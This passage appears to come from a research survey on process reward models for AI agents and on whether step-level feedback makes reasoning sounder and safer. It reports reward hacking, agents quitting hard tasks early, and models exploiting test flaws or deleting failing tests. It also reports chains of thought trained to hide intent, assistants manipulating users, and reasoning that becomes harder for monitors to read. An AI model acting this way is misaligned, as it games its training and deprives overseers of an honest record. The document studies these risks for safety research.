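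| Training method | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| GRPO with the rule | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| GiGPO | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 72.1% | 82.9% |

The rule worked worse than giving no step credit. The agent learned to look around, examine things and check what it was carrying, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. The decision model scored these actions near zero, and they almost disappeared.

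This shows that bad step credit can seriously harm training, but the rule was a weak baseline. The question given to the decision model lists what counts as progress in ALFWorld, including going to a place not yet searched and picking up an object the task needs, and what doesn't, such as returning somewhere without a reason. The rule had none of these criteria. Comparing the model with a rule that included them would show how much of the gain comes from the model's judgment and how much from the hints in the question.

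WebShop had a different problem: the scores were reasonable, but training on them discouraged agents from buying, which they must do to succeed. Untrained agents usually buy the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46. Every action was compared with the overall average of 0.20, which put purchases at a disadvantage. In a pilot run, the number of purchases in 128 attempts fell from 39 to 23 within three rounds. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing each action only with others of the same type, such as purchases with purchases. They also cut the weight w from 1 to 0.3, because at full weight the agent learned to delay buying. The decision model needed no training for WebShop, but the method still required someone to understand the environment and run pilot experiments.

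Part of the WebShop gain may not carry over to new tasks, because 91% of the test goals in the standard setup also appear in training. On goals kept out of training, DM-PRM reached 77.0% and GRPO 69.2%, a 7.8-point lead based on one run of each.

In the first 25 rounds of one ALFWorld run, the type of action explained 39% of the variation in the judge's scores and the outcome only 7%. The scores therefore did more than repeat the outcome, even though the judge had access to it. Failed attempts almost never scored higher on average than a typical successful one, so there was no sign of reward hacking at that stage. But 25 rounds is a short test, since Choudhury's agent only began to get worse after hundreds of updates.

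### Guiding an agent at run time

A PRM can also help an agent choose its next action without changing the agent's parameters. In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) built a PRM for web agents and tested this use. They argue that ordinary best-of-N is unsuitable for such agents. A model can discard seven of its eight solutions to a mathematics problem, but an agent that tries eight times to book a flight may buy tickets it can't return. A PRM can compare proposed actions before the agent takes any of them.

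Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task. For each proposed action, it writes feedback and estimates whether each item is complete, in progress or not done. The score is

score = average over the items of [ p(complete) + 0.5 × p(in progress) ]

For a flight booking with three items, an action that leaves one certainly complete, one certainly in progress and one not started scores (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5. The training data contain about 40,000 step-level annotations, which pair an expert's action on a real website with alternatives that language models proposed. Rules removed many of the alternatives that might also have worked, such as clicking on a search box before typing in it.

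GPT-4o-mini completed 23.6% of 165 web tasks alone and 34.5% when Web-Shepherd, a specialist PRM, picked the best of five proposed actions at each step. With the same help, GPT-4o improved from 31.5% to 39.4%. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, its own success rate barely rose and GPT-4o's fell to 26.7%, so training a specialist PRM was worthwhile in this case. Web-Shepherd also made mistakes by judging actions too early, such as giving a low score to scrolling down a page when the next screen held the information the agent needed.

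These gains don't show that Web-Shepherd would work as a training reward, and Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work because of its cost.

The same distinction applies to work on software agents. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) trains a PRM on attempts to fix real software issues and uses it to choose among a coding agent's possible actions, without full reinforcement learning. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses one judge both in training and at run time. The system writes a rubric for each issue, and during training the judge ranks complete attempts against it. At run time, the judge scores unfinished attempts, because running all the tests after every possible edit would take too much computation. Since the training reward applies to whole attempts, an improvement from it wouldn't be evidence that step-level credit helps.

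### How well judges assess actions

Which actions a judge gets wrong partly determines whether it is safe to train against. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests judges on single decisions, in which they must tell a correct tool call from an incorrect one given the full history. *AgentProcessBench* tests them on whole attempts, with 8,509 labeled actions from 1,000 attempts at searching, using tools and serving customers. An action gets +1 if it is correct and useful, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid link to a page that fails to load. Every later action that depends on a mistake also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

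Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of the actions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. This agreement is high for this kind of work, but the annotators could see labels from three language models. When other annotators labeled 100 of the attempts without seeing the models' labels, they matched the original labels 84% of the time.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models on this benchmark. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with long reasoning, labeled 81.6% of actions correctly but identified the first error, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of attempts. Newer models would probably do better. The two models examined most closely had the most trouble with neutral actions, which they often labeled as good. A reward with this bias would encourage harmless but useless actions, as the simple rule did in ALFWorld.

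The benchmark also shows how a step reward based on the share of correct actions could teach an agent to quit hard tasks early. The weakest agent completed the fewest tasks but still had a fairly high share of correct actions, because it gave up early on hard tasks and so made fewer further mistakes.

Step labels helped to choose among eight finished attempts at research tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as a reasoning judge, selecting by predicted outcome got 56.6% right, and using step labels to choose among the attempts predicted to succeed got 64.2%. These percentages imply a set of only 53 tasks, so the gain was four tasks. When the judge assessed each action independently instead of carrying earlier errors forward to later actions, the result fell to 50.9%.

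### A test at realistic scale

The training results are strongest for small models in simple environments. The largest model trained has 7 billion parameters, as does the largest in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), a separate study that trained agents with GRPO and GiGPO. In ALFWorld and WebShop, states often recur, which suits GiGPO, and goals are simple enough that a short question can describe progress. Neither may be true of large software projects and live websites. GiGPO should lose much of its advantage there, which would leave more room for a judge to improve training, but progress would also be harder to judge.

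These experiments can't show how large developers train their agents. DeepSeek's account of giving up on PRMs doesn't show this either, because it is about reasoning problems and includes no figures.

A more decisive experiment would start from one capable open model, train it on software and web tasks, and test it on projects and websites that never appear in training. Some copies would learn from outcomes alone, some with GiGPO or GraphGPO, some with a PRM trained on the agent's own attempts, and some with a general model as the judge. Every copy would get the same total amount of computation and interaction, including what is needed to build and run the PRM, so the copies trained on outcomes alone could make more attempts. Researchers would repeat each run several times and continue training well past the point where success levels off, since Choudhury's agent seemed to be doing well until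 then.

Two more controls would show whether the gain comes from the judge's good judgment or just from adding rewards. The first would shuffle the judge's scores among the steps of each attempt, so that they no longer show which actions earned them. If the shuffled scores worked as well as the real ones, the gain wouldn't come from finding the right actions. The second would replace the judge with a handwritten rule that uses the criteria in the judge's question. If the rule worked as well, developers wouldn't need the model wherever they could write such a rule. A PRM would be worth using only if it beat both controls, as well as GiGPO, GraphGPO and outcome training with the extra attempts.

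## Whether rewarding steps makes reasoning sounder and safer

Suppose two models get the same number of answers right, one trained on outcomes and the other with feedback on its steps. Someone who needs only the answers can use either. A student who copies the working to learn a method is worse off if a step is wrong, even when the answer is right. A developer who reads an agent's reasoning to find out why it deleted a file also depends on the quality of that reasoning.

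The student needs sound reasoning, in which every step is correct, but the developer needs faithful reasoning, which reflects what actually led to the action. A model could guess that x = 7 and then write correct algebra to justify the guess. The algebra would help the student, but it wouldn't show the developer where the answer came from. Some evidence suggests that step feedback makes reasoning sounder, but safety researchers disagree about how it affects faithfulness.

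### The first measurement of trace errors

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared ten versions of a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on grade-school problems. Some were first trained to imitate human-written solutions, which the team counted as process supervision. The others had only five worked examples in their prompt. Most versions then went through further rounds of training, in which the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from those that had the right answer or that a reward model ranked highest.

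For each version, annotators checked 200 solutions that reached the right answer. The trace error rate is the share of those solutions in which they found a wrong step. The low end of the range counts only solutions where both annotators found an error, and the high end counts those where at least one did.

| Training | Chooses among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Trace errors | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
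| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% |
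| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

Training on final answers got nearly as many answers right as imitating human solutions, with one to four tokens of human supervision per question instead of hundreds. The reasoning was less sound. In the paper's main comparison, the trace error rate was 12.4% for the best version trained on final answers alone and 3.8% for the version trained with a PRM. When an ORM, rather than the answer key, supplied the reward, the rate was 5.5%.

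The ranges are wide enough to change the ranking. If both annotators must find an error, the 12.4% falls to 2.1% and the 3.8% to 0.5%, or about four solutions versus one. The 5.5% falls only to 2.6%, so by that count the ORM's rewards did slightly worse than the answer key.

The main comparison also changes several things at once. With an ORM choosing the solutions in both cases, imitating human solutions alone cut trace errors from 12.4% to 4.4%. Replacing that ORM with a PRM cut them to 3.5%, and training on the PRM's scores did not reduce them further. The experiment is therefore better evidence for learning from good worked solutions, and for using a verifier to choose among solutions, than for rewarding steps during training.

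Some of these errors would hardly mislead anyone. The paper's example is a problem about a man called Tyrion who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated six masks a day and 12 in two days, but wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". The sentence is nonsense, though the arithmetic is fine. (The team picked this example because it was bad, so it may not be typical.)

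### Outcome-trained judges that check steps

The versions that used an ORM had surprisingly low trace error, given that the ORM was trained only on outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77% of the time.

Part of the reason may be that an ORM can't predict later mistakes. In the algebra example from the start, the expansion 3x − 6 + 4 = 19 is correct but the final answer is wrong. Nothing in the first two steps justifies a low score, so the score from an ORM that sees only those steps matches the step label, not the outcome label. But the team found a similar pattern at the last step, where no later mistakes are possible. They suspect that checking whether the steps look right is easier to learn than working out the answer independently.

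They warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Elsewhere, a bad step can improve the measured result. If users report more satisfaction when an assistant manipulates them, a judge trained on their ratings could learn to score manipulation highly.

Versions that had learned from human solutions were also better at selecting which questions to skip. When the model that used a PRM to choose solutions could skip the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The reduction was about threefold for the version trained only on final answers. Sounder reasoning may make a verifier's confidence more informative, though the team did not test that explanation. On unfamiliar pre-algebra questions from MATH, every version got 60% to 70% wrong, with no clear trend by type of supervision.

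### Unsupported reasoning in newer models

There seems to be no comparable human check of right answers from today's leading models. The closest recent measurement comes from Nie and colleagues, who trained small models to answer questions about a supplied text. A larger language model judged whether the text supported each sentence of the reasoning. Among sentences behind right answers, it judged 21% unsupported for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and 8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

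To see whether this mattered, the team had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported sentences. The smaller model gave unsupported answers 59% of the time and the larger one 49%. These rates are close to a worst case, because the team kept only the question that caused the most errors out of five for each sample. Still, they show that a false claim that doesn't affect one answer can make a later one wrong.

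Ordinary outcome training made the smaller model's answers better supported but its reasoning less well supported. That fits the worry that outcome rewards reinforce bad reasoning when the answer happens to be right. But outcome training didn't make the model more vulnerable to the new questions, where its share of supported answers rose from 41% to 53%. Training with step rewards as well raised that share to 66%.

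The full method cut unsupported sentences behind right answers from 21% to 7.5% in the smaller model and from 8.3% to 5.4% in the larger. Besides scoring each sentence, the PRM found the first unsupported one, so the model could try again from just before it. Across five datasets, training raised the share of the smaller model's answers that had support from 66.2% to 79.8% with these second attempts, but only to 67.2% without them. For the answers at least, locating the error seems to have mattered more than adding the PRM's scores to the reward. Larger models may behave differently, and the judge may have made mistakes.

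### The argument that supervising steps is safer

The safety case for process supervision is older than most of these experiments. Stuhlmüller and Byun made this case in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, which was building AI tools for research. They point out that engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before it produced any results, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. A process-based AI system would earn trust in the same way. Someone reviewing the evidence on iron supplements, for instance, would split the work into finding studies, checking their methods and combining the good ones, with feedback on each part.

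Outcome measures are proxies that can't fully separate what seems good from what is good. As systems become more capable, it may become easier for them to raise their score by corrupting the measure than by doing the task. Stuhlmüller and Byun call process supervision "safety by construction" because it doesn't rely on such a measure. Process supervision could also work on tasks like 30-year forecasts, where the outcome comes too late to train on.

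Uesato and colleagues give an example of this. An assistant trained to maximize users' total satisfaction could earn more reward by steering them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If a person instead rates each action when the assistant takes it, and that rating is the action's whole reward, the assistant may still influence its users. But training no longer favors this influence, because an action's later effects don't add to its reward.

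Many PRMs would lose this protection. Monte Carlo labels and implicit rewards come from outcomes, so manipulation would score highly if it led to satisfied users. Adding later step scores to an earlier step's credit, as the step-score version of GRPO does, would also reward an action for influencing later ratings. Uesato and colleagues avoided this in their own PRM training by treating each step as a separate episode. A note in *Thoughts on process-based supervision* gives the idea a newer name, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", which means that each action is trained only on its own score, but the judge considers the action's long-term effects when scoring it.

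Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to build systems from parts whose roles people understand, with as little hidden computation as possible. A PRM instead scores text from one large network and doesn't inspect the computation behind it. A PRM can therefore reward a procedure that people endorse without establishing that the network follows it.

Lightman and colleagues argued for PRMs on the grounds that process supervision directly rewards reasoning people approve of and is more likely to produce reasoning people can interpret. Safer methods often reduce performance, which discourages developers from using them. This loss is known as an alignment tax. Because their PRM chose right answers more often than their ORM, they wrote that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning the safer method also performs better. They added that no one knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

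That conclusion went further than the experiment, which used the verifiers only to choose among solutions. Training against step scores has since caused problems, including reward hacking. Stuhlmüller and Byun had expected pressure toward end-to-end training instead, because it can almost always improve any one measure. DeepSeek's choice of outcome rewards for R1 is consistent with that prediction.

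### How rewarding the reasoning could make it less informative

The main objection to the safety argument is that written reasoning may not reflect what drives the answer, and that grading it could widen the gap. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, explains why reasoning models' chains of thought are useful to overseers. On hard tasks, these models need the text as working memory, because a long series of dependent calculations has to pass through it. When training rewards only the final answer, nothing directly penalizes a model for writing down a bad plan. Models that exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack" first, and an automatic monitor can look for such remarks.

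Rewarding the reasoning itself gives the model an incentive to write steps that satisfy the judge, in addition to steps that help solve the problem. According to OpenAI research quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, directly training a chain of thought to meet specific criteria can remove signs of intent to misbehave from the text while leaving some of the misbehavior in place.

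Korbak and colleagues write that process supervision might make reasoning less faithful, but that it could also lead models to reason in safer ways and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. If it greatly improved a model's alignment and made the model only slightly harder to monitor, they think developers might reasonably accept that tradeoff. They also warn that with enough outcome training, a model's reasoning could drift away from ordinary English, since no reward depends on a person being able to follow it.

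*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, or how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, from coverage, or how much of the reasoning needed for the answer is written out. A PRM that rewards clear, correct steps could improve legibility while reducing coverage. For example, a policy might still work from a rough guess but stop writing it down, because the PRM would mark it as wrong.

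### What the reward applies to

Whether a policy learns to hide its reasoning depends heavily on what the judge checks for. A PRM that checks whether −6 + 4 is −2 rewards something that also helps the policy reach the right answer, so the policy gains little by hiding its real calculation. But if a judge penalizes suspicious or offensive remarks while cheating on a test still earns the outcome reward, the policy does best by cheating without mentioning it. The evidence for concealment applies most directly to this second kind of judge. Rewards for correctness may do less harm, but Korbak and colleagues say researchers still don't know how much pressure, or what kind, makes a chain of thought much less useful to monitors.

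Which text the judge reads also matters. In the experiments of 2022 and 2023, the model wrote one solution that served as both its working and its explanation. Reasoning models now usually write a long private chain of thought and then a separate answer. Developers can check every line of a proof or report written for a reader without grading the private reasoning that came before it. They can also penalize a coding agent for deleting a failing test without penalizing the sentence in which it considered doing so, so that the monitor can still read that sentence.

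This separation is incomplete. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network writes the reasoning and the visible output, so training the output to look good can affect the reasoning too. A judge that reads the private reasoning before scoring an action also puts direct pressure on that reasoning again. Still, scoring only the visible output keeps most of the benefit for students who need a sound explanation, with less risk to the honest record that developers need.

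Developers' stated policies mostly favor leaving a model's private reasoning ungraded. In March 2025, OpenAI recommended against "applying strong optimization pressure directly" to the chains of thought of leading reasoning models, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz. Taken literally, that would rule out using a PRM to strongly reward correct private reasoning, as well as penalizing suspicious remarks. In a later post on how well models can control their chains of thought, OpenAI still lists direct pressure among the things that could make them harder to monitor. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it changed its training to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

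Keeping to such a policy has been difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. For the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a news item on the investment site Webull reports that Anthropic estimates exposure in at least 2.7% of training episodes and aims for under 0.1% in future. These figures measure how often the reward could have responded to the reasoning, but not how much the models changed as a result.

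Leaving reasoning ungraded may also not be enough to keep it informative. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, September 2026) reported concerns that a change made for efficiency would weaken oversight. Researchers quoted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (The Next Web, 2026) thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, found that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about misbehavior than earlier models' did. Like a human monitor, a PRM can't evaluate a step that the model never writes down.
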